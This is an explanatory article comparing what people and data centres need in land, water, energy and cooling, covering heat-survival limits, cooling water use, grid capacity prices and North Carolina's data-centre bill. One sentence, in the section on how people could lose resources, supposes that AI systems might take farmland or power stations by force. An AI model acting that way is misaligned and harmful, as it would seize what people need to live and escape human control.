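# Competition for Land, Energy and Cooling between People and Computers

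## What people and computers each need

People need food, fresh water, oxygen, and surroundings cool enough for the body to shed heat in order to survive. Computers mainly need electricity, but running them uses some of the same resources. A data centre (a building that houses computers and their power and cooling equipment) occupies land, usually takes power from a grid that also serves homes, and in many designs evaporates water. At today's scale, this is mostly a matter for local planners and electricity regulators. It would matter far more in a machine-dominated economy, where AI systems and robots do most of the productive work and use most of the energy. Could computing then deprive people of resources they cannot live without, and if so, how?

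People disagree about whether computers can "compete" with them. In *AI vs. Humans as Processors in an Environment*, a thread on the Physics Forums website, BillTre treats any two users of a limited supply as competitors. Another member, jack action, replies that a machine has no needs, so the real contest is between the people who own the machines and the people who live nearby. BillTre's definition is enough for tracking physical resources, since a litre that a cooling tower evaporates has left the river whichever view one takes. The reply matters more for working out who could stop that water use.

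### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A watt is one joule of energy per second, and a 100-watt lamp uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in ten hours. Each larger unit of power is a thousand times the last: the kilowatt (a kettle draws two or three), the megawatt, the gigawatt (roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor), the terawatt and the petawatt.

Statistics on data centres usually report the energy used in a year, in terawatt-hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power, so one terawatt-hour a year is about 114 megawatts running day and night.

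### What a body needs

A 75 kg person consumes about 100 W, according to *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (2020). That is 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories of food. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's use at 400 kilocalories a day, about 20 W, while *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts it at 12 W. A resting adult uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, including about 49 in the brain, as *Synapses* reports. Burning food releases roughly 20 kilojoules per litre of oxygen, which implies 83 W for the whole body and 16 W for the brain, so 100 W and 20 W are fair round numbers.

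Growing a person's food takes much more than the 100 W their body uses. Plants worldwide store chemical energy at about 90 TW, and farming and forestry take almost 10 TW of that, according to Halloy (2025) in *The Physics of Sustainability*. *How does the earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (2011) gives a figure of about 30 TW because it uses an older, broader estimate that people appropriate 40% of plant growth. All human bodies together use about 0.8 TW, so people take roughly 12 to 40 times as much plant energy as they metabolise, depending on the estimate. Some of it is timber, and much of it is animal feed.

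Cropland and pasture absorb 5,449 TW of sunlight, at an average of 111 W per square metre, according to a table in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022). These figures imply an area of about 49 million square kilometres, or some 6,000 square metres for each of eight billion people. The land supporting each 100-watt body therefore absorbs about 680 kilowatts of sunlight. People need so much land to supply the little energy their bodies use because photosynthesis is very inefficient.

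Energy can substitute for fresh water through desalination, which takes about 4 kilojoules per litre with membranes, according to the same table. Desalinating three litres of drinking water a day for one person would take only 0.14 W of continuous power. Growing food requires far more water. A common rule of thumb is 3,000 litres a day for one person's food, and desalinating all of that would take about 140 W, more than the body itself uses. At present, rain supplies most of this water without desalination. Oxygen is the need least at risk, since a body uses only about 360 litres a day and the atmosphere holds an enormous stock.

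### How much heat a body can stand

A body that produces 100 W of heat must also lose 100 W, or it warms up. Filingeri and Koch Esteves (2025), in *How hot is too hot for people?*, write the balance as

$$M - W = K + R + C + E \pm S$$

where *M* is the rate at which the body releases energy from food, *W* is the mechanical work it does, and *K*, *R*, *C* and *E* are the losses by conduction, radiation, convection and evaporation of sweat. *S* is the heat left over, which the body stores. Once the air and nearby surfaces are hotter than the skin, the conduction, convection and radiation terms change sign and heat flows inward. Evaporation then has to carry away everything.

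How well sweating cools the body depends on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can reach in given air. (The name comes from a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb.) It equals the ordinary air temperature when the air is saturated and can be twenty or thirty degrees lower when the air is dry. Sherwood and Huber proposed that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C is the limit of human survival, which *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes as one of the most cited proposals. Skin sits at roughly 35 °C, and sweat cannot cool it below the wet-bulb temperature of the surrounding air, so at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C the body can no longer lose heat to the air.

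This limit assumes an ideal case, in which an unclothed person of average size sits still in the shade, is fully used to heat and sweats normally (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023, *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*).

Laboratory trials have found that people can begin to overheat well below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. In *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022), researchers at Pennsylvania State University had young adults do tasks about as strenuous as ordinary daily life while heat stress in the chamber increased. They looked for the point at which heat stress becomes "uncompensable", meaning that the body can no longer shed as much heat as it gains and its temperature keeps rising. In humid air at 36 to 40 °C, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of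 30.55 °C, and no participant's limit reached 35 °C. In hotter, drier air, it happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures.

A short test like this might not predict what happens over a whole day. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* describes a direct check, in which a team ran 12 volunteers through a similar stepped protocol, then brought participants back for up to nine hours at 42 °C and 57% humidity, just above their estimated limit. Their core temperatures climbed without levelling off, and many could not finish. Popular Science's *The world is heating up. How much can our bodies handle?* reports the threshold from this work as a wet-bulb temperature of 26 to 31 °C. But the long exposure was at a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C, so the nine-hour result by itself is strong evidence against treating wet-bulb temperatures near 35 °C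 as safe, and weaker evidence for a threshold as low as 26 °C.

A person can also lose heat balance without dying. Vanos and colleagues modelled death directly, taking a core temperature of 43 °C as fatal, and found six-hour survival limits of 25.8 to 34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for people over 65. The lowest limits apply to very hot, dry air, where sweat could evaporate faster than a person can produce it. The 21.9 °C limit, for example, is for 10% humidity and an air temperature of 46.4 °C. In very humid air, the modelled limits are within about a degree of 35 °C.

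*HomoTherm*, an open-source model of human heat exchange, and two of the other models in a four-model comparison put the survival limit above 37 °C wet-bulb, rather than at 35 °C, when sweating does not limit heat loss. HomoTherm lets the core and skin warm up, and warmer skin can keep losing heat in air where skin fixed at 35 °C could not. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues that the search for one threshold is mistaken, because shade, wind, activity and drinking water decide whether a given person in a given place stays in heat balance. That seems right, but 35 °C is still a useful reference point for people at rest in humid air. For anyone who has to move about, real difficulty starts several degrees lower.

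People survive worse conditions by going indoors and turning on the air conditioning. They then need electricity to stay alive, so their needs start to overlap with those of computers.

### What a computer needs

According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, a data centre has racks of servers, storage and networking equipment, along with cooling, batteries for power interruptions, backup generators and a grid connection. Practically all the electricity that enters the computing equipment leaves it as heat, so removing heat is as basic a requirement as supplying power.

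AI has concentrated the need for power and cooling in a very small space. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single advanced rack the size of a large refrigerator could by 2027 draw as much peak power as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers. The rack also needs chips and memory, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through at least the end of 2027. The site needs a grid connection and floors that can carry racks heavier than a pick-up truck. Grid connections in the United States are slow enough that some developers are building their own gas-fired plants.

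Computers don't need food, oxygen or a mild climate. Processors commonly run with internal temperatures of 80 to 100 °C, and since heat flows from hot to cold, a chip at 85 °C can shed heat into humid 45 °C air that would kill a person. Evaporative cooling, like sweating, is limited by the wet-bulb temperature, but a sealed loop with a dry radiator is not. Today's computers still depend indirectly on what people need, because people build the chips, repair the racks and run the power stations. Capable robots would weaken that dependence.

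### One scale for both

According to the IEA, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW, and the total is expected to roughly double by 2030. By comparison, *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) estimates that 1.5 billion terawatt-hours of sunlight reach the Earth each year, with about 30% reflected. That leaves roughly 120,000 TW for the planet to absorb. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* uses slightly different inputs and gives about 124,000 TW.

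| Flow of energy | Average power |
|---|---|
| One human brain | 12–20 W |
| One human body | 100 W |
| Laptop processor | 150 W |
| Frontier, a leading supercomputer | 21 MW |
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 TW |
| Eight billion human bodies | 0.8 TW |
| People's total energy use | about 20 TW |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | 32 TW |
| Growth of all plants | 90 TW |
| Sunlight that cropland and pasture absorb | 5,449 TW |
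| Sunlight that the whole Earth absorbs | about 120,000 TW |

Data centres already use about 7% as much power as all human bodies, or as much as 550 million people get from their food. They account for only about 0.3% of people's total energy use of 20 TW, though this somewhat understates their share because the total counts fuel before power stations lose part of it as heat. The total is up from 17 or 18 TW in slightly older estimates and comes to 2,500 W per person, about 25 times what a body uses. Most of it goes to buildings, transport and industry, but it also runs tractors, fertiliser factories and water pumps, so people could not cut their use to 100 W each and still feed themselves.

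The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as people use, and two million times as much as data centres use. Energy is therefore not scarce in absolute terms, but collecting it takes land, equipment and time, and all of it ends up as heat.

### How people could lose a resource

Economists call land a fixed factor, an input to production whose supply investment cannot increase. By contrast, when demand for memory chips rises, manufacturers build more factories and the shortage eventually ends. The payment for using land over a period is called rent. In a hypothetical case, a hectare yields a farmer $500 a year after all other costs, and a company could earn $20,000 a year by covering it with solar panels and servers. The company can offer far more rent than the farmer, and the supply of land cannot grow to bring the rent back down. Many other inputs are fixed only for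 a while. A region with no spare grid capacity this year may have plenty in ten years.

Being outbid is one way people could lose land, power or water. It requires only a buyer who can pay more, even one with no hostile intent, and it hurts some people more than others. A farmer who owns the hectare can take the $20,000 and buy food elsewhere, as long as someone still grows it. A tenant or labourer with no land gets nothing from the sale and may have to pay more for bread.

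Even if people never sell their land, emissions, a falling water table or waste heat from a very large machine economy could spoil their fields or cities. Sherwood and Huber's original modelling suggested that a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would occur every year somewhere on Earth only after 5 to 7 °C of global warming. In later models, it occurred around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3 to 4 °C of warming, though not every year. Nobody owns the planet's capacity to radiate heat to space, so a user can fill it up without paying unless a government makes them pay.

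Given the means and a reason, a state, an armed group or (more speculatively) a set of AI systems could take farmland or power stations by force, rather than by outbidding people or as a side effect. Outbidding also relies partly on force, since a company that outbids a farmer for a hectare relies on courts and police to keep the farmer off it. Whether people keep a resource they cannot afford depends on whose claims those courts recognise.

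## How data centres get rid of heat, and what it costs in water and power

Computers turn practically all their electricity into heat. A processor is made of microscopic switches, and each time one flips, a little charge flows through a resistance and warms it. The computer does no lasting mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Its fans move air, but friction soon turns that motion into heat, and the light that sends results out along optical fibres carries negligible power. A site whose computers draw 100 MW therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat.

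### From the chip to the outside air

Inside the server hall, either air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. Fans are enough for ordinary servers. AI racks are usually too dense for that, so operators run liquid through cold plates (metal blocks with channels inside, clamped to the chips) or immerse whole servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid circulates in a closed loop and gives up its heat at a heat exchanger, so this stage consumes no water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of American data centres' demands on public water systems, reports that air still removes about a fifth of the heat or more in a liquid-cooled rack.

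Data centres then use different methods to move the heat out of the building. A cooling tower trickles warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over finned pipes. It loses no water, but it can't make the coolant any cooler than the air. If the coolant is still too warm for the computers, a chiller, which is a large refrigerator, makes up the difference. Its compressor moves heat from the coolant into a hotter fluid, which then sheds the heat through a tower or a dry cooler. Many sites combine these methods, using dry cooling for most of the year and evaporating water only on hot days.

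The phrase "closed loop" confuses many people because a site can have a sealed loop at the chips and still evaporate water outside. Han and colleagues describe a data centre under construction in Indiana whose owner advertises a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water. The owner has also secured water capacity of 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day for evaporative cooling during the hottest weather.

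### The water cost of evaporation

Evaporating a kilogram of warm water takes about 2.4 megajoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules. Each kilowatt-hour of heat therefore evaporates

$$\frac{3.6\ \text{MJ}}{2.4\ \text{MJ/kg}} = 1.5\ \text{kg}$$

of water, or about 1.5 litres. A 100 MW site produces 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so if it cooled itself only by evaporation it would lose about 3.6 million litres a day. It would have to withdraw more than that, because evaporation leaves minerals behind and operators flush out some of the water before the minerals build up. American data centres evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, which would put this site's withdrawal at 4.8 million litres.

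Operators report water use as water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres a site consumes divided by the kilowatt-hours its computing equipment uses. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures from five hyperscalers (technology companies that run very large data centres for their own services) and seven colocation companies, which rent space to others. The company averages range from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour. The pooled average for all twelve is about 0.57, a little over a third of the 1.5 litres that cooling by evaporation alone would need. At that rate, a site with 100 MW of computers would consume 1.4 million litres on an average day.

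Most of the gap comes from climate and design. In cool weather, outside air can cool a data centre without any water, and some sites never evaporate water at all. Even a wet cooling tower removes some of the heat by warming the air that passes through it.

On a hot day, a data centre can need more water than its servers' heat alone could evaporate. A site with 100 MW of computers and evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 1.9 to 9.5 million litres a day, and in hot climates possibly more than 19 million. Flushing and safety margins account for some of the excess. Some designs also spray water into hot outside air before it reaches the equipment, so they use water to cool the air as well as the servers.

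### Trading water for electricity

The matching measure for electricity is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling, power conversion and lighting add 10% to the computing equipment's energy use. The five hyperscalers reported PUEs of 1.08 to 1.16, and the colocation companies 1.23 to 1.46.

Dry cooling raises PUE, and it does so most in hot weather. Suppose the computers need coolant at 20 °C on a 40 °C afternoon, and the chiller has to reach 50 °C to push heat into the outside air. Thermodynamics sets the least work *W* that can move an amount of heat *Q* up that slope, with temperatures in kelvin:

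$$W_{\min} = Q\,\frac{T_{\text{hot}} - T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{cold}}} = 100\ \text{MW} \times \frac{323 - 293}{293} \approx 10\ \text{MW}$$

Real chillers need perhaps two or three times the minimum power, so this site would use 20 to 30 MW to run them. On a cold night, it could turn them off. A cooling tower in dry desert air might cool water to 25 °C on the same afternoon, so the chillers would need to do very little cooling.

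Company disclosures are roughly in line with this. One company runs two sites in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporation has an annual average PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the one that relies heavily on it. The difference is much larger at the summer peak. One technology company says that evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana campuses will cut electricity demand by 25 to 35% when the grid is under most strain, so dry-cooled campuses would need between a third and a half more power at those hours. The lower end of that range agrees with the chiller calculation, but the upper end looks high for a modern site.

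Comparing companies doesn't reveal the trade-off between water and power, because climate, age of buildings and choice of equipment vary along with the cooling method. For example, the hyperscaler with the lowest PUE, 1.08, also has a very low WUE of 0.14. The two Nevada sites are a better guide.

Racks that accept warm liquid reduce the trade-off between water and power. If coolant can enter the racks at 45 °C, a dry cooler can supply it on a 38 °C afternoon without a chiller or evaporation. Han and colleagues agree that liquid-cooled AI servers tolerate warmer coolant and so can use outside air for more of the year. But the part of the load that still depends on cool air needs additional cooling in hot weather, as do the storage and networking machines nearby, which may be why the Indiana site needs so much water.

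Power stations also consume water. A coal-fired plant that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity releases 1.5 kilowatt-hours of waste heat for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it delivers. Some of that heat goes up the chimney, and removing the rest by evaporation takes about two litres of water. A data centre that draws its power from such plants may therefore cause more water to evaporate at the plants than at its own cooling towers. For data centres in general, power stations typically account for the larger share of the water consumed. Little of the water that power stations consume is drinking water, and wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water.

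Dry cooling saves water overall, even though the power station evaporates more water to supply the extra electricity. If dry cooling adds 10% to a site's electricity use, the power station evaporates an extra 0.2 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while the site saves up to 1.5 litres. Even if it adds 30%, the power station evaporates only 0.6 litres more. The drawback is that dry cooling needs the extra electricity at the hours when power is scarcest.

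Evaporative cooling saves far more energy than it would take to replace the water by desalination. At the 4 kilojoules per litre given earlier, desalinating the 3.6 million litres that a 100 MW site evaporates in a day would take an average of only 0.17 MW, while evaporation saves perhaps 20 MW or more on a hot afternoon. Real desalination plants use more energy than that, and pumping water inland adds to it, but the total is still far less than the savings. Where water limits data centres, the cause is usually a local shortage of rivers, pipes, treatment plants or legal rights to water.

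### Small national totals, large peaks

The 2024 data cover hyperscalers that run about 86% of American hyperscale computing and colocation companies that run about 22% of American colocation computing. Scaling up each group to its whole sector gives roughly 80 billion litres of water consumed on site in the United States in 2024, excluding smaller in-house facilities. The colocation part of this estimate could be well off because it is based on seven companies. The total is about 0.6 litres a day per American, compared with the roughly 300 litres a day an American typically uses at home.

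Han and colleagues project that data centres will consume 230 to 420 billion litres of water in 2030 if water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level, and about half as much if it falls by 10% a year. At the higher range, data centres would take 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw. Irrigation accounts for 43% of all withdrawals in the contiguous United States and thermal power stations for 42.5%, though the power stations return most of theirs. Public supply is part of the remaining 14.5%, so data centres would account for less than 0.2% of the national total.

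Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. If all of them consumed water at the same rate as the twelve American companies, they would consume roughly 280 billion litres a year on site at most, or a tenth of a litre a day for each person on Earth. If power stations consumed another two litres for every kilowatt-hour, the total would be less than half a litre a day per person, compared with about 3,000 litres a day to produce one person's food.

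Totals like these explain much of the impatience with stories about AI's water use. The blogger Andy Masley says it is completely wrong that AI uses a bottle of water per prompt, or that data centres in normal operation cut off their neighbours' supply. The arithmetic supports his point about the bottle. Even with fully evaporative cooling at both the data centre and the power station, half a litre of water corresponds to about 140 watt-hours, enough to run a 150 W laptop processor for most of an hour. A short text answer should need far less energy.

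But a water utility has to size its pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day, which annual totals don't show. At data centres, the peak day's use is often six times the average and sometimes more than ten times. Data centres also evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, compared with 12% for the average customer of a public water system. They therefore return less of it, which in a dry basin leaves less for towns downstream.

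Northern Virginia's almost 300 data centres used nearly 2 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW, or only about 70,000 litres a day each. But the county utility, Loudoun Water, which serves more than 300,000 people, could struggle to meet demand if every site relied on evaporative cooling in summer.

| Water flow | Million litres a day |
|---|---|
| 100 MW of computers at the twelve companies' average rate | 1.4 |
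| 100 MW of heat, all lost by evaporation | 3.6 |
| Peak allocation for 100 MW of computers, outside hot climates | 1.9–9.5 |
| Peak capacity for the Indiana data centre | 30 |
| Average spare treatment capacity, all US community systems | 2.7 |
| Average spare treatment capacity, systems serving over 500,000 people | 36 |

The spare-capacity figures are only a rough guide because they come from a 2006 federal survey, the latest of its kind. More recent cases also show limited capacity. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority replied that "we just don't have the water". More than half of California's urban suppliers report no surplus over a year. The works that will serve the Indiana site and the surrounding district will cost more than $1 billion and take about six years, so the data centre may not run at full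 capacity before 2031.

Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new peak water capacity by 2030 if their water intensity stays at its 2024 level. For comparison, New York City supplies an average of about 3.8 billion litres a day. The estimate for data centres is the least certain of the paper's projections, because operators rarely disclose peak use and may reserve more water than they ever draw. Water intensity may also fall, since a shortage of capacity is already pushing some operators towards dry cooling.

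A utility without spare capacity normally refuses a new customer or makes it pay for an expansion, so the households already connected keep their water. But supplying a data centre can leave a community less room to grow. One Virginia county acknowledges in its own records that raising a data centre's allocation from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development in the area. Money can solve part of this problem, but finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

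### Warming around data centres

Cooling equipment only moves heat out of the building, so the air nearby may get warmer. Between June and October 2025, researchers at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with fast temperature sensors around four data centres in the Phoenix area. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 MW and used mainly air-based cooling. The team used several cars to measure upwind and downwind air at the same time. Downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at times 2.2 °C warmer, and they could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away, according to the university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

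Measuring both sides at once removes most of the effect of changing weather. Differences between the two neighbourhoods, such as more paving on one side, could still affect the result, although they should partly cancel out if the wind changes direction between drives. Four sites in one desert city are a small sample, but the size of the difference is plausible for plumes that leave the condensers 8 to 14 °C hotter than the surrounding air.

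In Phoenix's dry heat, warming the air by 0.8 °C raises the wet-bulb temperature by only about a quarter of a degree. A cooling tower would release the same heat mostly as water vapour, which would barely raise the air temperature but would raise the wet-bulb temperature by about the same amount.

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger claim, based on satellite data. It compared land surface temperatures around thousands of data centres outside dense cities with each site's average over the previous five years. It found that temperatures rose by an average of 2.07 °C when a site opened, with a 1 °C rise still detectable 4.5 km away, and estimated that 343 million people could be affected.

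Masley objects that a satellite measures the temperature of the ground and roofs, which can differ greatly from that of the air. Roofs and car parks in the sun are at least 20 °C hotter than grass. If new ones cover a tenth of a satellite pixel half a kilometre wide, the pixel's average rises by 2 °C even if the computers are off. The study has no comparison group of warehouses or shopping centres to separate the two explanations.

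He also checks whether waste heat could warm the ground by 1.5 °C. Spread over a circle of 1.6 km radius, the heat from a 100 MW site comes to 12.5 watts per square metre. Keeping the ground there 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square metre, even if none of the heat blew away. Because most of it does, he estimates that the waste heat warms the ground by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

This calculation is convincing for the wide area, and it doesn't conflict with the Phoenix measurements, since a plume can warm the nearest streets and then disperse. There is still no good explanation for why the satellite temperatures jump in the month a site opens and then stay flat, when construction takes many months and operators add servers gradually. Masley says this puzzles him. Even stranger, the smallest rise at any site was 0.3 °C, although weather alone can push one month's surface temperature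 a degree or more below its average. An error in the study's data processing seems at least as likely as a real effect.

### North Carolina's Senate Bill 730

Public anger about water has led to proposals to restrict evaporative cooling by law. North Carolina's Senate Bill 730, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would require closed-loop cooling and ban evaporative or open-loop systems at data centres with a peak monthly demand of 100 MW or more, according to NC Political News' *Ratepayer Protection Act would add rules for data centers*. The explicit ban matters because a rule requiring only a "closed loop" might allow a design like Indiana's.

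On the hottest day, the ban would prevent up to about 3.6 million litres of water from evaporating at a site with 100 MW of computers. If the Nevada comparison applied here, the site would need about 7 to 11 MW more electricity on average. At the summer peak, the chiller calculation puts the extra demand at 20 to 30 MW. North Carolina's humid summers make cooling towers less effective, which would reduce this extra demand somewhat, and racks cooled with warm liquid would reduce it further. Even so, ten such sites could add a couple of hundred megawatts to the grid's load on the afternoons when households use the most air conditioning.

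The power for those afternoons would come partly from old plants. The bill would stop Duke Energy, the state's monopoly utility, from retiring coal or gas plants until it has permission to build a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW, according to WHQR's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026). Some of the water saved at the data centres would evaporate at power stations instead, though the state would still save water overall.

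The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that three of the bill's provisions concern it, including the cooling mandate. Katey Zimmerman, a riverkeeper with the water protection group Sound Rivers, said that the bill's steps on data centres were incomplete and that the bad seemed to outweigh the good (Weston, 2026, *Local water protection nonprofit*). *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (WFAE, 2026) reports that local governments could ask developers to assess effects on water and on heat in the surrounding area, but the bill would not require this.

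WHQR's *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (2026) reports that the state House passed the bill 69 to 44 on 3 June 2026, largely along party lines. That is the last vote reported, and the bill was still pending on 2 July. Democrats broadly supported the data-centre rules but expected the power-plant provisions to raise electricity bills. They tried to separate the two, and the Republican majority refused.

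## How a shared electricity grid divides power between data centres and households

Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on who pays for new equipment. Both matter more now because demand is growing quickly and the growth is concentrated in relatively few places.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the roughly 415 they used in 2024. The 2025 figure was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that data centres' use would double to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world total. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at 1,000, assuming governments carry out their stated policies. The projection would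 be higher without shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

A grid has to be able to supply the most a customer might draw, which is well above the customer's average use. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW, more than twice their average use in 2025. The IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites by satellite. Together they have about 17 GW of capacity, an average of about 180 MW each, and would reach about 50 GW when complete. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. At full power, it would use as much electricity as nearly 800,000 American homes.

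In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand the grid can now support. The IEA doesn't expect all of it to be built.

### How a new load reaches a household bill

In many countries, power stations sell electricity in auctions that each cover an hour or less. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first, and every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive one needed. Suppose a region uses 10,000 MW, its cheaper plants can supply exactly that much at $40 per megawatt-hour, and the next plant, an old gas turbine, charges $90. A new 500 MW data centre then raises the price to $90 for everyone. The data centre pays $45,000 an hour for its own power, while the other customers together pay $500,000 an hour more than before. In most hours the effect is much smaller, and if high prices last, they attract new power stations.

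Some grids also pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., buys this capacity in auctions, each covering a year that starts in June. The auction for 2028/29 set a price of $325 per megawatt per day, according to BTW Media. At that price, capacity for a household that draws 3 kW at the peak would cost about $356 a year, or $30 a month.

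The remaining cost is for power lines and substations. A utility recovers this cost, plus a return for its investors, through charges that last for decades. Regulators sort customers into classes, such as households and factories, and assign each class a share of the cost, often according to how much electricity the class uses when demand peaks.

Because most of these costs are fixed, a new customer can push the charge up or down. Suppose a utility's lines cost $1 billion a year and it delivers 20 terawatt-hours, so it charges 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 4 terawatt-hours. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the $1 billion is spread over 24 terawatt-hours and the charge falls to 4.2 cents. If the utility needs new lines costing another $300 million a year and shares the cost among everyone, the charge rises to 5.4 cents. The regulator could instead make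 the data centre pay the whole $300 million, and everyone else would still pay 5 cents. In general, other customers gain when a data centre pays more than the extra cost it causes.

### What has happened to prices

The clearest evidence that data centres raise costs comes from PJM's capacity auctions. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculates the cost of each auction with data centres removed from the demand forecast, and attributes the difference from the actual cost to them. For 2027/28, the difference was $6.5 billion, or 40% of the actual cost, which means the auction cost about 65% more than it would have without data centres.

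| Year starting in June | Total capacity cost | Attributed to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

These figures come from three reports in the trade publication Utility Dive, and the 2025 row is calculated by subtraction. A price cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, held down prices in the later auctions, so the falling share doesn't mean that data centres matter less. Without the cap, the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more.

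The data centres themselves will pay part of the $6.3 billion for 2028/29. If they account for a tenth of the capacity PJM bought, the monitor's figures imply that the price would have been about $222 per megawatt per day without them. The household that draws 3 kW at the peak would then pay about $9 a month more because of data centres. The real effect varies because some utilities own power stations or have long contracts and buy little at the auction price.

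The monitor's method also assumes that the same power stations would have been on offer with or without data centres. Some old plants might have closed if prices had been lower, so the true effect could be smaller than calculated. But the auctions took place in a tight market, where a modest change in demand changes the price a lot, so data centres are unlikely to have had only a minor effect.

About $6.2 billion of this $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 is for data centres that developers had not built at the time of the auction, Utility Dive reports. If those sites are late or never open, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. The forecasts can also change quickly. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, calculated that utilities' requests to add large users to PJM's forecast for 2028 had grown from about 19 GW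 to 32 GW in one year.

Electricity bills have risen by 10% or more for some households in the region. According to S&P Global (2026), some states have considered leaving the PJM market, and others have issued executive orders to fund credits on household bills.

The evidence elsewhere is more mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared retail electricity prices across American states and found that rising demand can lower rates, because it spreads fixed costs over more sales. The IEA's November outlook found no clear link yet between growth in data-centre capacity and rising electricity prices.

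Comparisons like these can miss local harm. Developers look for places with cheap or spare power, so low prices may attract data centres as well as result from them. The average price across all customers can also fall while households pay more, if large users get better terms. The PJM increases are also recent, since the first expensive capacity year began only in June 2025. The two sets of findings are compatible because new demand tends to lower prices where a grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't, as is now the case in PJM.

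### Who can outbid whom

An accelerator (a chip that specialises in AI calculations) might draw 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, cooling and other overheads. That is a little more than an average American home draws. If the accelerator rents for $2 an hour, it earns about $1.40 per kilowatt-hour ($2 ÷ 1.4), which is about eight times the roughly 18 cents that American households pay. It would earn about four times the household price at a rent of $1 an hour, and a newer chip that draws 2 kW and rents for $4 an hour would earn about eleven times that price.

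Most of that money has to pay for the chip. Suppose the accelerator, with its share of the server and building, costs $40,000, lasts five years and is rented 80% of the time. It has to earn about $1.50 per rented hour to give investors a 10% annual return. That leaves 50 cents for electricity, or about 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the owner pays any staff. A company deciding whether to build could therefore afford perhaps twice the household tariff. If rents fell to $1.50 an hour, it would have no money left for electricity and wouldn't build.

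Once the company has bought the chip, the $40,000 is spent whether or not the chip runs, so it is worth running whenever the electricity costs less than the rent it brings in. During a shortage, the owner would pay up to about $1.40 per kilowatt-hour to keep it on.

Global figures also suggest that electricity is a small part of the cost of data centres. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, all the power they used in 2025 would have cost just under $50 billion, while investment in them that year was $565 billion. Even doubling the electricity price would do little to discourage companies spending on this scale.

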